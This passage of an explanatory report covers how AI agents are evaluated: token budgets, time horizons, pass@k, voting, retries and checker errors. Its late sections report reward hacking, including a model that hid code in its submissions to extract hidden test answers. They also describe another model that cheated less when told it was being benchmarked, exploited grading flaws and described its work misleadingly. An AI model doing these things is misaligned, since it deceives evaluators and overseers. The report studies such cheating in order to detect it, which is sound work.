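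The direct check is better evidence than Ord's chart on whether AI work is becoming unaffordable relative to human work. Ord's point about diminishing returns within a single model still holds. AISI's hacking tests needed 20 times the tokens for a horizon six or seven times as long, so the tokens needed per hour of horizon roughly tripled. That calculation has the same flaw as Ord's and probably overstates the rise, but a tester who wants to know a model's limits should expect the last gains in horizon to take more tokens than the earlier ones.

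### Rebuilding whole programs

*MirrorCode*, a benchmark that the research organisation Epoch AI developed with METR, shows the budgets involved when tasks take weeks. The model has to write a new program that gives exactly the same output as an existing one, including on tests the model never sees. It can run the existing program but cannot see its source code or use the internet. The 25 target programs range from small Unix utilities to interpreters and cryptography tools.

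According to Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026), many coding benchmarks allow about $1 to $10 per task. On MirrorCode, most attempts in the original study had a budget of 1 billion tokens, with more for the largest programs. The power law would suggest roughly this budget, since 17 working weeks take 680 million tokens if an hour of human work takes 1 million and b is 1.

Claude Opus 4.7 rebuilt gotree, a program of about 16,000 lines for handling evolutionary trees, in 14 hours and for $251. Epoch AI estimates that an engineer without AI would need 2 to 17 weeks. At Ord's $120 an hour, that is $9,600 to $82,000, so the run cost 0.3% to 2.6% as much. This is one successful run that Epoch AI picked as an example, and even the best versions of gotree failed one of 2,001 tests. Another run, on one of the largest programs, cost $2,600 and lasted 19 days.

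Opus 4.7 had the highest solve rate in the original results, at 56%. Clark (2026) reports that, across all models, 17 of the 25 programs had at least one perfect run and four more had a run above 99%. A benchmark that stopped at $10 would have recorded hardly any of these successes on the larger programs.

The programs are open source, so the models have probably seen some of the original code in training. Epoch AI screened for memorisation and found that models rebuilt some programs they showed no sign of having memorised, and failed to rebuild others they showed signs of having memorised. It thinks memorisation did not dominate the results but can't rule out that it helped.

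MirrorCode's public leaderboard now allows 10 billion tokens per attempt but only seven days. An attempt as slow as the 19-day run would reach the time limit long before it finished, so the time limit may restrict slow models more than the token limit does.

Token budgets in the hundreds of millions are no longer unusual for long coding tasks. In Vals AI's *Code Migration* (2026), where models rewrite working programs in another language, Claude Sonnet 5.5, the leading model in October 2026, used an average of 352 million tokens per test, at a cost of $76. That is about 22 cents per million tokens, a price that makes sense only if most of the tokens were cheap rereads of earlier text.

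### Where long horizons become hard to measure

A generous budget doesn't help if the test has too few long tasks. The METR suite in use in early 2026 had about 230 tasks, none longer than 30 hours, and in May METR added a warning that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) notes that METR's estimate for Claude Opus 4.6 was about 12 hours, with a 95% confidence interval of 5.3 to 66 hours.

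When a model solves most of the long tasks, there is too little data on where it fails, so its estimated horizon depends on the shape of the fitted curve and can change in unexpected ways. When METR replaced all of Opus 4.6's failures on tasks under 15 minutes with successes, its 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to 9 because the fitted curve became steeper, even though the altered results were strictly better. Leaving out the tasks METR had made public lowered the horizon to about 7 hours, and almost all of that drop came from a handful of machine-learning tasks.

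The human times are also imprecise. METR estimates that 80% of individual human attempts fall within about a factor of three of a task's true length, and 80% of researchers' guesses within a factor of four. Correcting for this noise might lower the 50% horizons of the best models by around 30%, but METR says the reduction could be anywhere from zero to 60%.

In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) found that a systematic error in the human times, as large as the usual difference between two people, moves the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis. The pace of progress is therefore much safer to quote than any one model's horizon, provided the budget was large enough for all the models.

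Equal steps on the scale also differ in difficulty. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, refitted METR's data without assuming that difficulty rises steadily with the logarithm of human time. Difficulty for AI barely rose between tasks that take humans about 2 minutes and tasks that take them about 30. Going from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases.

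For some models, METR also has to decide what counts as a success. When it evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June, METR (2026) detected more cheating than in any other public model it had run in its ReAct scaffold. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that revealed the expected answer. The model's time horizon depended heavily on how METR treated such runs.

In November, METR published new measurements in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). It added more open-ended work and tasks that take people far longer than the old ones, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that recent models such as GPT-6 Astra can now finish tasks that take people about a working week,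 and that the time horizon doubles roughly every 3.6 months. The 16-hour ceiling was thus a limit of the old tasks. The models did much worse where success is a matter of judgement. When METR asked them to design new AI evaluations, its staff found none of the designs useful.

METR (2026) points out that all the tasks in its suite are self-contained, whereas most human projects that take months involve working with other people. Neither more tokens nor more test items will solve this problem, and it is not clear what a horizon of three years would mean for such work.

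## One long attempt or many short ones

A tester with 10 million tokens for a task can let one agent use them all or start ten agents from scratch with 1 million each. Serial scaling puts the extra compute into a single attempt, where each step builds on earlier ones, while parallel scaling divides it among independent attempts. Parallel scaling produces several answers, so the tester also needs a rule for turning them into one score.

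### Right at least once, or right every time

The most common rule is pass@k, the chance that at least one of k attempts is correct. Chen, Tworek and colleagues (2021) used it in *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* to test an early OpenAI programming model, also named Codex, on 164 short problems. They checked every solution with unit tests, small programs that compare the code's output with the expected result.

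The obvious way to measure pass@5 is to make five attempts per problem and see whether any succeeds, but the result depends heavily on luck. Chen and colleagues instead made n = 200 attempts per problem, counted the c successes and calculated

pass@k = 1 − C(n−c, k) / C(n, k)

where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items from a. The fraction is the share of all possible groups of k attempts that contain only failures. Suppose an agent succeeds in 2 of 10 runs. There are 252 ways to choose five runs, and 56 of them include no success, so pass@5 is 1 − 56/252 = 0.78.

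Chen and colleagues show that calculating pass@5 directly from the observed success rate, as 1 − 0.8⁵ = 0.67 for a rate of 20%, gives a biased estimate. If the true success rate is 20%, the true pass@5 is 67%, but a set of ten runs often contains more or fewer than two successes. Averaged over all possible outcomes, this shortcut gives only 59%, while the counting formula gives 67%.

The best settings also depend on k. A higher temperature makes a model pick less probable tokens more often, so its attempts vary more. For one of the Codex models, the best temperature was 0.2 for a single attempt and 0.8 for 100 attempts. A tester who calculates both scores from the same runs will probably understate one of them.

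The formula assumes that the attempts are interchangeable. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) points out that this is true only if earlier attempts leave the environment unchanged for later ones. If one agent deletes a file and the tester doesn't restore it, the next agent faces a different task.

Being right once in k attempts is of little use to a company whose agent handles refunds. Yao, Shinn and colleagues (2024), in *τ-bench*, a benchmark of simulated customer service, introduced pass^k, the chance that all k attempts succeed:

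pass^k = C(c, k) / C(n, k)

An agent that succeeds in eight of ten runs has a pass@5 of 100% and a pass^5 of 22%. In the simulated shop, GPT-4o succeeded on about 61% of single attempts, but its pass^8 was about 25%. Recent models can still be inconsistent. On one group of 48 tasks in *DMAIC-Bench* (2026), a test of multi-stage data analysis, GLM-5.3-Flash solved 54% of the tasks at least once in three attempts and 31% in all three.

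### Choosing an answer without the answer key

A high pass@k means that at least one of the k attempts is probably correct, but someone still has to identify it. Chen and colleagues describe pass@k as the result of letting an oracle that knows the unit tests pick the best attempt. A programmer with thorough tests can pick out a correct attempt in much the same way, and so can a mathematician with a program that checks formal proofs. Someone who asks ten copies of a model about a rash and gets four different diagnoses has no similar way to tell which one, if any, is right.

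Majority voting picks the model's most common answer over many attempts, so it needs no answer key. The correct answer wins if it gets more votes than any single wrong answer, even if it gets less than half of them. If a model gives the correct answer 40% of the time and spreads the rest evenly over six wrong ones, a vote over many attempts will almost always be right. But if it gives the correct answer 30% of the time and one particular wrong answer 50% of the time, the vote will almost always be wrong, even though pass@10 is 97%. In that case the user would do better with a single answer, which would be right 30% of the time.

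Voting also needs answers that software can match. It works for numbers and multiple-choice questions, but two correct programs rarely have the same text.

In best-of-n selection, the user generates n answers, scores each one and keeps the highest. The score can come from a reward model, which is trained to predict how good an answer is, or from a much simpler measure. Chen and colleagues chose the solution whose tokens the model had rated most probable on average. Their best model, Codex-S, solved 37.7% of the problems with one attempt and 44.5% when they chose among 100 attempts this way. When they used the unit tests to choose instead, it solved 77.5%.

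*Inference-Time Amplification of Weak Reasoning Models* (2026) proposes measuring a selection method by how much of the possible gain it recovers:

share recovered = (score with the method − pass@1) / (pass@k − pass@1)

For Codex-S, that share is 6.8/39.8, or 17%. A low share means better selection would help. If the share is high, only a better set of answers to choose from will raise the score much further.

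Newer selection methods use more than the final answers. Zhou, Xiong and Tan (2026), in *TRACE*, trained a small model to choose among completed web searches by comparing the evidence behind each answer. With 16 attempts per question, it averaged 78.6% on three sets of long search tasks, 3.1 points more than majority voting. On shorter web questions, its choice from eight attempts scored within 0.4 points of a majority vote among 64 attempts. In *The Virtues of Brevity* (2025), even the crude rule of picking the shortest of a reasoning model's solutions did at least as well as voting. This makes sense if a model tends to write more when it is uncertain.

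The table shows what a user would need to get each kind of result.

| Measure | What counts as success | What the user needs |
|---|---|---|
| pass@1 | A single attempt is right | Nothing extra |
| pass^k | All k attempts are right | Nothing extra, since it describes reliability in repeated use |
| Majority voting | The most common answer is right | Several attempts, with answers that software can match |
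| Best-of-n | The highest-scoring answer is right | Several attempts and a scorer that works without the answer key |
| pass@k | Any of the k answers is right | A dependable way to check every answer |

### Equal averages can hide different abilities

Suppose a model succeeds on 20% of attempts, averaged over a benchmark. If every task has a 20% chance of success, pass@10 is 1 − 0.8¹⁰, or about 89%. If instead the model always solves a fifth of the tasks and never solves the rest, pass@10 is 20%, and more attempts would not raise the score. Testers therefore have to run each task several times and calculate pass@k for each task before averaging.

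Comparing pass^k with the average success rate can show whether a model is equally reliable on every task or much more reliable on some than others. If GPT-4o had had a 61% chance of solving each retail task in τ-bench, it would have succeeded eight times out of eight on only 2% of them. It actually did so on 25%, which means that it solved some tasks almost every time and others much less often.

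The spread between tasks also determines how fast pass@k rises. For one task with success rate p,

pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ,

so the chance of failing every time shrinks exponentially. Averaged over a benchmark, it often shrinks far more slowly. Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025), in *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?*, traced this to a small number of tasks with very low success rates. After a few dozen attempts, the model has solved nearly everything else, and further progress depends on these stragglers.

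If tasks' success rates are spread evenly from 0 to 100%, the average chance of failing k times in a row is 1/(k + 1). That leaves 9% of the tasks unsolved after ten attempts, and halving that share takes about twice as many attempts. If every task had a 50% success rate, only 0.1% would remain unsolved after ten attempts.

Schaeffer and colleagues found the slow pattern in mathematics problems and in attempts to make models comply with harmful requests. Llama 3 8B was an exception. Every harmful prompt worked on it within the number of attempts allowed, and the attackers' success rate rose faster than for the other models.

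A task that a model solves once in a thousand tries looks impossible in a test of 100 attempts. Schaeffer and colleagues address this by estimating the distribution of success rates across tasks and using it to predict pass@k for larger k. On artificial data, where they knew the correct answer, this method estimated the long-run trend as accurately as ordinary curve fitting did, while using roughly 100 to 10,000 times less compute. It still has to assume a shape for the part of the distribution that the tester can't see.

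### Ten thousand tries

The best-known experiment on repeated attempts is in *Large Language Monkeys* (Brown, Juravsky and colleagues, 2024). Two Llama 3 models made 10,000 attempts at each problem in two sets of mathematics word problems, a set of formal proofs and a set of programming contest problems. Another model, DeepSeek-Coder-V2-Instruct, made 250 attempts at each of the real software bugs in SWE-bench Lite.

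Brown and colleagues use "coverage" for the share of problems that at least one attempt solves, which is the same as pass@k. On SWE-bench Lite, coverage rose from 15.9% with one attempt to 56% with 250. The best system at the time solved 43% with one attempt. In many of the experiments, coverage grew by a roughly constant number of points each time the number of attempts increased tenfold. Brown and colleagues fitted it with

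c ≈ exp(a · kᵇ)

where c is the coverage and a and b are fitted constants, both negative when coverage rises towards 100%. The fit was poor for some combinations of model and benchmark, especially on the formal proofs.

Repeated attempts could also save money. Five attempts by DeepSeek at each SWE-bench Lite problem cost $10.80 in total and solved 29.6% of the problems, while one attempt at each by Claude 3.5 Sonnet cost $51 in total and solved 26.7%. These costs cover only the attempts. The benchmark's own tests identified the correct solutions, and a developer with an unfixed bug would seldom have such tests ready.

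The mathematics word problems had no automatic checker, and selection almost stopped improving. On MATH, coverage for the smaller Llama model rose from 82.9% with 100 attempts to 98.4% with 10,000. Brown and colleagues tried majority voting, a reward model and a combination of the two to select answers, and the largest improvement over the same range was from 40.5% to 41.4%. According to the paper's summary, such methods level off at several hundred attempts, but in the detailed results they were nearly flat after about 100.

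Voting levels off because a correct answer that appears once in a thousand attempts can't get more votes than a common mistake. The reward model failed for a different reason, since it only had to pick out one good solution. Brown and colleagues suspected that correct answers might come from nonsensical reasoning, which would leave a scorer with no sound reasoning to detect. They read 105 solutions with correct answers to the easier word problems, and over 90% had sound reasoning. A better scorer should therefore be able to find more of the correct solutions.

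Some of the coverage is probably still luck. Pythia-160M, a tiny model, had 0.27% coverage on MATH with one attempt and 57% with 10,000. Only the final answer counts on MATH, and many answers are small whole numbers, so thousands of guesses will match some of them by chance. The check of the reasoning used a much larger model on an easier benchmark, so it doesn't rule out luck here. On programming contests, where guessing is much harder, every Pythia model scored zero even with 10,000 attempts.

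The gap between coverage and voting also depends on the model. *From Discovery to Decision* (2026) reanalysed the public Llama 3 samples and found that, with 1,024 attempts, the gap was only 3.0 points for the larger model on the easier word problems.

When a score rises in a straight line against compute on a logarithmic scale, each additional point requires multiplying the total compute by the same factor, so the line can make progress look healthier than it is. Forethought's *Inference Scaling & the Log-x Chart* (2025) calls this pattern the "characteristic signature of brute force" and notes that OpenAI's chart of o1's score against thinking time has the same shape. The shape alone doesn't show whether a model uses extra compute better than repeated attempts would. The essay recommends plotting repeated attempts, and ideally human performance, on the same chart.

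METR had a similar surprise on RE-Bench, its set of open-ended research engineering tasks in machine learning. In *Many Benchmarks Scores Would Appear Much Higher*, a post by METR researchers, joelbkr writes that they expected 2024 models to plateau quickly. Instead, the best score among k attempts kept rising with k. The curve seemed to flatten slightly between 12 and 20 attempts, but straightened out when they collected more data. The score within a single attempt did typically level off as the attempt went on.

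On RE-Bench, a user could obtain these best-of-k scores, because agents can usually see their score while they work. A simple scaffold could run several attempts one after another and keep the highest-scoring solution. Few ordinary jobs provide a running score, so the result applies best to work such as making a program faster or a model more accurate. Forethought also points out that in METR's chart, people's scores rose more steeply with extra time than any model's.

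### Revising an answer or starting again

When an agent continues from its previous attempt instead of making several in parallel, it can learn from earlier mistakes, but it may also get stuck on a bad idea.

*Scaling LLM Test-Time Compute Optimally Can Be More Effective than Scaling Parameters* (Snell, Lee and colleagues, 2025) compared repeated revision with fresh starts on MATH, using a version of Google's PaLM 2 trained to revise its answers. On easy questions, using all the compute for revision worked best. On hard ones, a mixture of revision and fresh starts worked better, presumably because the model's first idea was more often wrong. Choosing the mixture to suit the difficulty matched or beat ordinary best-of-n with about a quarter of the compute. When revising, the model turned about 38% of its correct answers into incorrect ones, so a selection step had to choose among all the versions.

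Gu, De and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Performance Gap Between Parallel and Sequential Sampling in Large Reasoning Models*, found a clearer advantage for independent attempts. They tested models including Gemini 2.5 Flash and Qwen3-14B, comparing up to eight independent solutions with up to eight produced in sequence on the 2025 AIME exam, and ran a similar comparison on programming problems. Independent solutions did better in both subjects.

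Gu and colleagues tested three explanations:

- Parallel attempts end with a vote or a selection step, which might account for their lead. Giving the sequential attempts the same step narrowed the gap in some cases but did not close it. Even a perfect selector left parallel attempts ahead.
- Earlier solutions make the prompt longer, which might confuse the model. But adding up to 32,000 tokens of irrelevant code did not lower Gemini's accuracy.
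- Seeing an earlier answer might discourage the model from trying something new. The evidence supports this one. Sequential solutions were more alike, and the models spent far fewer tokens thinking about them. In one example, Qwen3-14B gave 147 as its answer twice in a row with nearly the same argument, when the correct answer was 735.

This comparison gave each method the same number of solutions, not the same number of tokens. The models used less reasoning when revising, so the sequential solutions took fewer tokens, and the gap would probably be smaller if both methods used the same number. The models also weren't specifically trained to revise, whereas Snell and colleagues' PaLM 2 was, which may explain much of the disagreement between the studies.

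A longer chain of reasoning is another way to use compute serially. *Fewer Bits, More Tries* (2026) compared one attempt with reasoning to eight attempts without it, using public tests to choose among the eight. On one set of programming problems, the eight attempts scored within 0.2 points of the single attempt and took less than half the time. On another, the single attempt scored 1.3 points higher and was also faster. On a third, the eight attempts scored 1.3 points higher in about the same time.

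Parallel attempts do much worse when each step depends on the one before. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* tested this on its long chains of look-up-and-combine steps, using Gemma 3 models. At each turn, the model either reasoned before answering or gave many quick answers and took a vote. The two methods used about the same number of tokens. Voting helped only slightly, far less than reasoning. If most of the quick answers contain the same mistake, that mistake wins the vote and carries into the next step.

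### Splitting a fixed budget

For agents that can work for millions of tokens, the most direct evidence comes from McFadyen and colleagues. They split a total budget B equally among one, two, five or ten runs and counted a task as solved if any run found a correct answer. They simulated the shorter runs by cutting off longer runs they had already recorded.

The table compares one run with ten at the largest budget for each benchmark, averaged over six models.

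| Benchmark | Total budget (tokens) | One run | Ten runs | Total budget at which ten runs overtake one |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HealthBench | 10 million | 50.1% | 78.4% | About 23,000 |
| Humanity's Last Exam | 5 million | 41.7% | 60.6% | About 219,000 |
| Terminal-Bench 2.0 | 10 million | 65.7% | 72.0% | 5–10 million |
| FrontierMath | 10 million | 62.5% | 65.3% | 9–10 million |
| SWE-Bench Pro | 30 million | 67.3% | 70.1% | 23–30 million |

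On Humanity's Last Exam, splitting the token budget into several runs starts to help when each run has only about 22,000 tokens, because the agent has no tools and can answer a question quickly. On SWE-Bench Pro, splitting doesn't help until each run has more than 2 million tokens. The agent has to read the code, make its changes and test them before it can succeed, and each new run has to repeat most of that work.

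The best split may be somewhere between one run and ten. Suppose an agent needs 3 million tokens to finish a task, succeeds half the time when it has that many, and gains nothing from more. With 10 million tokens in total, a single run succeeds 50% of the time. If the tokens are divided equally among three runs, the chance that at least one succeeds is 88%, but ten runs would all fail because each stops at 1 million.

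The gain on Humanity's Last Exam reliably measures pass@k. In a check against two stronger models, the automatic grader had wrongly accepted only one of 2,186 incorrect submissions. But a user without the answer key would not get 60.6%, because they would not know which of the ten runs had the correct answer. Even the 41.7% for a single run counts a question as solved if any submission in the run was correct, and half of the runs had oracle feedback.

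The HealthBench gain is harder to interpret. HealthBench gives replies partial credit, and McFadyen and colleagues appear to count a run as successful if its best reply scored at least 0.38, the median for all runs. About half of single runs therefore succeed by construction. The grader is also noisy, and taking the best of ten runs favours replies it scored too high, so some of the 28-point gain is probably noise. McFadyen and colleagues argue that the errors should cancel out because the grader scores replies too high about as often as too low, but that would be true of an average, not of the best of ten runs.

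The 2.8-point gain on FrontierMath is too small to mean much. It amounts to two of the 72 model-problem pairs (six models on 12 problems).

The comparison gives one run and ten runs the same token allowance, but they may not use the same amount. For example, few runs on Humanity's Last Exam used up their 5 million tokens. Restarting can use tokens that a single run would have left unused, so part of the benefit may come from more total work. Agents also stop early on other benchmarks. According to joelbkr, agents on PostTrainBench have ten hours to improve a language model, but Claude Sonnet 4.5 and several GPT-5 Codex models stop after about two to four hours on average.

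Newer models tended to gain less from splitting on all five benchmarks. McFadyen and colleagues measured this with Kendall's τ, which compares every pair of models and is −1 if the newer one always gains less. It ranged from −0.33 on SWE-Bench Pro to −0.73 on Terminal-Bench. Six models make only 15 pairs, and −0.73 means the newer model gained less in 13 of them. Any one of these results could be due to chance, and because the benchmarks share the same six models, their agreement is weaker evidence than five independent results would be.

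Some decline in the gain from splitting is inevitable, because a model that already solves most tasks in one run has less room to improve. But that can't explain why splitting lowered some scores. On FrontierMath, GPT-5.2, GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6 all did worse with ten short runs than with one long one, and so did Opus 4.6 on Terminal-Bench. These models had apparently learned to solve problems that take more than a million tokens of continuous work.

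## When retries and feedback inflate a score

An agent can also get several tries within a single run. McFadyen and colleagues gave credit if any submission in a run was correct, and in half of the runs they also told the agent whether each submission was right. Users who don't already know the answer can rarely give this feedback, so these scores may be higher than the model would get in ordinary use.

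### Retries with and without feedback

In the runs without feedback, the agent got the message "Your answer has been saved" after every submission. A further prompt then invited it to refine the answer or try a substantially different approach. In the HealthBench runs with feedback, the agent saw how many points its answer had earned.

The table shows how many percentage points retries added to the first submission's score, averaged over six models. The last column shows how many submissions it took to get 90% of that gain. For HealthBench, a reply counted as a success if it scored at least 0.38.

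| Benchmark | Gain without feedback | Gain with feedback | Submissions for 90% of the gain (without / with) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Humanity's Last Exam | 9.3 | 25.2 | 12 / 13 |
| SWE-Bench Pro | 12.7 | 16.0 | 4 / 3 |
| HealthBench | 12.7 | 15.7 | 3 / 3 |
| Terminal-Bench 2.0 | 8.4 | 12.4 | 14 / 5 |
| FrontierMath | 5.3 | 7.5 | 3 / 3 |

On Humanity's Last Exam, models answered correctly on the first try about 24% of the time. Retries raised the same models' score to about 33% without feedback and 50% with it, about twice the first-try score. Feedback made a statistically significant difference to eventual success only on this benchmark and on SWE-Bench Pro.

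Feedback probably matters so much on Humanity's Last Exam because the agent has no tools to check its answers. Without feedback, 98% of runs ended because the agent kept submitting essentially the same answer. An agent told that its answer is wrong has a reason to try another. Among successful runs, those with feedback took slightly more submissions on average, which suggests that feedback keeps agents searching longer rather than leading them to the answer faster.

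McFadyen and colleagues left out the exam's multiple-choice questions because an agent with retries could have tried each option. Open questions can have the same weakness. Suppose a model has narrowed a question down to four equally likely answers. A user who asks once will get the right answer 25% of the time, but on a test with retries and feedback, the model can submit all four in turn and is certain to get credit.

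### Best, first or last submission

Let A be the share of runs with at least one correct submission, F the share whose first submission is correct, and L the share whose last submission is correct. Then

A − F = share of runs that start with a wrong answer and later find a correct one

A − L = share of runs that find a correct answer and end on a wrong one

Neither share can be negative, so crediting a run for any correct submission never gives a lower score than crediting only the first or only the last. Subtracting the second line from the first gives L − F, which is what a user gains by letting the model revise and taking its final answer. This gain is positive only if more runs go from wrong to right than from right to wrong.

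When McFadyen and colleagues rescored the no-feedback runs by first or last submission, scores fell most on HealthBench. In these runs, the model receives no signal that a reply was good, but it is repeatedly prompted to change something. HealthBench grades each reply against separate criteria written by physicians, some of which deduct points, so a rewrite that improves one part can easily lose points elsewhere.

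Noise in the grading probably adds to the apparent drop after a good reply, because a lucky score tends to be followed by an ordinary one. The small language model that graded HealthBench differed from the consensus of two stronger models by a standard deviation of 0.24, on a scale that runs roughly from 0 to 1. If those errors were independent, the highest-scoring of three equally good replies would score about 0.20 too high on average. The errors cluster on particular questions, so the true effect is smaller.

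On SWE-Bench Pro, where agents can run their code, they usually kept a correct solution once they had one. McFadyen and colleagues report that scores there did not drop at all. This must refer to scoring the last submission, since scoring only the first would remove the 12.7 points that retries added. Those points are therefore a real benefit, because a developer who asked the agent to keep revising and took its final version would get nearly all of the gain.

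Scoring the last submission can be too strict elsewhere, because few users would keep asking for changes after a good answer. Scoring the first submission is closest to ordinary use, where the model answers once. A user could also have another language model choose among the submissions. In a small pilot by McFadyen and colleagues, this recovered much of the lost score on some benchmarks.

### When feedback is realistic

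McFadyen and colleagues consider feedback most realistic where an outside check already exists, such as running code, verifying a formal proof or reading the output of a tool. In a hacking task, for example, an attacker knows when the break-in has worked. Feedback is less realistic for open-ended expert questions, such as making a diagnosis, because someone who could reliably tell the model that its answer was wrong would often not have needed to ask.

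Even in programming, the agent may get more help in an evaluation than in real use. The feedback on SWE-Bench Pro came from the benchmark's own tests, which developers seldom have for an unfixed bug. Similarly, the feedback on FrontierMath comes from comparing the agent's answer with a known solution, which doesn't exist for an open research question.

### Checkers that accept wrong answers

Most of the checks that users do have make mistakes. Let a be the share of attempts that are right, c the share of right answers the checker accepts, and f the share of wrong answers it accepts. By Bayes' rule,

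P(right | accepted) = a·c / (a·c + (1 − a)·f)

Suppose 5% of attempts are right, and the checker accepts every right answer but also 10% of the wrong ones. It then accepts 14.5% of all attempts, made up of the 5% that are right and another 9.5% that are wrong, so about two thirds of the accepted answers are wrong.

More attempts do not improve this ratio. If the model tries up to ten times and stops when the checker accepts an answer, it will get an answer accepted 79% of the time but will be right only 27% of the time. With unlimited attempts, the figures are 100% and 34%. A benchmark scored with the same faulty checker would report 79% and 100%.

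Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024), in *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*, measured this on HumanEval, the 164 programming problems that Chen and colleagues had used for pass@k, and on a second set of simple problems. They used the original unit tests as the checker and a much larger set to determine which solutions were correct. One faulty solution was supposed to pick out the positive numbers in a list, but it also turned decimals into whole numbers. It passed the original tests because they contained only whole numbers.

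The weaker a model was, the larger the share of its accepted solutions that were wrong. For some models, the share that were right was below GPT-4o's single-attempt accuracy, so they could not match GPT-4o however many times they resampled. The formula predicts part of this difference between models, since a smaller a gives a lower result even when the checker is equally good for every model. Stroebl and colleagues suspect that weaker models also write more fragile code, which is more likely to contain errors that the tests miss. Much of the effect came from problems whose tests were poor. On 70 of the 150 HumanEval problems they analysed, fewer than 90% of the accepted solutions were right.

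They also asked how many attempts are worth making if a wrong answer does harm. A correct accepted solution earned 1 point, an incorrect one lost up to 8 points, and finding no accepted solution earned nothing. Computing carried no penalty. When the penalty for an incorrect solution was 4 points, the best limit was five attempts or fewer for all four Llama models in the comparison. When the penalty was high enough, it was best not to try at all.

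The best number is so low because repeated rejection is a sign that the task is hard. Take the same checker, and suppose that half of the tasks are easy, with 80% of attempts right, and half are hard, with 5% right. If the checker accepts the first attempt, that attempt is right 88% of the time. If the checker rejects the first three, the task is almost certainly a hard one, and an accepted fourth attempt is right only 38% of the time. When a wrong answer costs C points, another attempt is worthwhile only if

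P(right | accepted) > C / (1 + C),

which is 80% for C = 4. An accepted second attempt is right 69% of the time, so in this example the user should stop after one.

These results come from older models writing short functions, and the best number of attempts varied. For the Code Llama models, it was much higher when errors carried a small penalty. But more recent work on agents found a similar pattern. Li and colleagues found what they call a "verification gap" in search, coding, reasoning and tool-use tasks. Extra attempts raised the chance that at least one was right, but the accuracy of the agents' final answers lagged behind.

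Wrongly accepted answers explain very little of the large gain on Humanity's Last Exam. At the error rate found by checking the grader against two stronger models, a run with ten wrong submissions, about the average, has only a 0.5% chance of getting credit by mistake. The grader also rejected 22 of 184 correct answers, so its errors probably lowered the scores overall.

### Exploiting the grader

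A model can also look for ways to make the grader accept bad work. METR (2026) defines cheating as raising the score by exploiting bugs in the test environment or using strategies that the task forbids. METR had described increasingly clear cases in its June 2025 post *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking*.

Retries can let a model extract answers from the tests meant to check its work. When METR tested GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model, the model hid code in its intermediate submissions that revealed information about the task's hidden tests.

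METR calculated the model's 50% time horizon under three rules for the runs in which it had detected cheating:

| Treatment of cheating runs | 50% time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failures (METR's standard rule) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as successes | Over 270 hours | Not given |

The scoring rule alone changes the result by a factor of more than 20. METR doesn't consider any of the three figures a robust measurement.

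Each rule for scoring runs that involve cheating biases the result differently. Suppose 50 of an agent's 100 runs succeed honestly, 30 fail and 20 succeed by cheating. Its score is 50% if cheating counts as failure, 62.5% if the tester discards those runs, and 70% if they count as successes. Had cheating been impossible, the agent might have solved some of the 20 tasks properly, so its honest score would be between 50% and 70%. Discarding the runs avoids bias only if the agent cheats equally often on easy and hard tasks. When METR discarded GPT-5.6 Sol's cheating runs, it had no data left on several long tasks, which matter most for measuring a long horizon.

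All of this depends on finding the cheating, because any that is missed still counts as success. METR uses language models, keyword searches and manual checks to flag suspicious runs, and then several people review the flagged runs and decide the scores. METR makes about 1,000 runs per model. The whole process usually takes at least one to two weeks, although the runs alone should take only about a day.

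METR believes that the scaffold's prompts and the exact wording of the tasks can also affect how much an agent cheats. A prompt that urges the agent to get the highest possible score might therefore bring out both more ability and more cheating.

The newest models seem to cheat less. Cawley (2026), in *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems*, covers a report that the latest OpenAI and Anthropic models are far less likely to cheat on complex tasks. peralice (2026), in *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, found a similar improvement in test environments that were mostly honeypots, which deliberately include an opportunity to cheat. Claude Fable 5.2 cheated in about 10% of runs, compared with about 30% for Claude Opus 5.5, the next best model.

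But that improvement may not carry over to ordinary benchmarks. In one honeypot, Fable 5.2 cheated 34% of the time. When peralice added a line to the prompt saying the environment was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour, the rate fell to 7%. The same line made almost no difference for the earlier Fable 5.1, with rates of 57% and 53%. Fable 5.2 also exploited real grading flaws in a Terminal-Bench task, for example by moving work outside the part of the program that the test measured. The experiments took only a couple of days, and peralice calls the results very tentative.

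They also show how a reviewer can miss cheating. Fable 5.2's descriptions of its work were so convincing that peralice at first thought the automatic grader had flagged honest runs by mistake. But the numbers the model reported using differed slightly from the ones in its code, and the difference mattered. Reviewers therefore need to compare the agent's account with what it did.

### Answers online and in the training data

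An agent with web access may download the published solution, as often happened in Liu and Han's early SWE-bench runs. Testers can detect this by checking the trajectories for downloads.

Answers that the model saw in training are harder to detect, because recalling them leaves no download in the record. If a model has memorised a share m of the tasks and solves a share s of the others, its score is

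m + (1 − m)·s

A model that solves 40% of unfamiliar tasks and has memorised 10% of the test will score 46%. On a small test, a few memorised tasks are enough to distort the result. On the 12 public FrontierMath problems, memorising one that the model would otherwise have failed adds 8.3 points, which is most of the average gain that McFadyen and colleagues found from raising the token budget tenfold. But a memorised answer should take few tokens, so it may raise the score equally at small and large budgets and leave the gain from a larger budget unchanged.

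Comparing results on public and private tasks could help check for memorisation, but the two groups of tasks may differ in other ways. Claude Opus 4.6 had a shorter time horizon without METR's public tasks, almost entirely because of a few machine-learning tasks. The model may have memorised those tasks, or may just have been good at that kind of work.

### Tuning on the test and reporting the best run

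Like agents, developers can make repeated submissions with oracle feedback. They do this when they try new prompts on the test tasks and keep only those that raise the score. Some of the changes they keep will have worked by luck. Others will help, but only on this test, such as an instruction to save files in the folder where the benchmark's grader looks for them.

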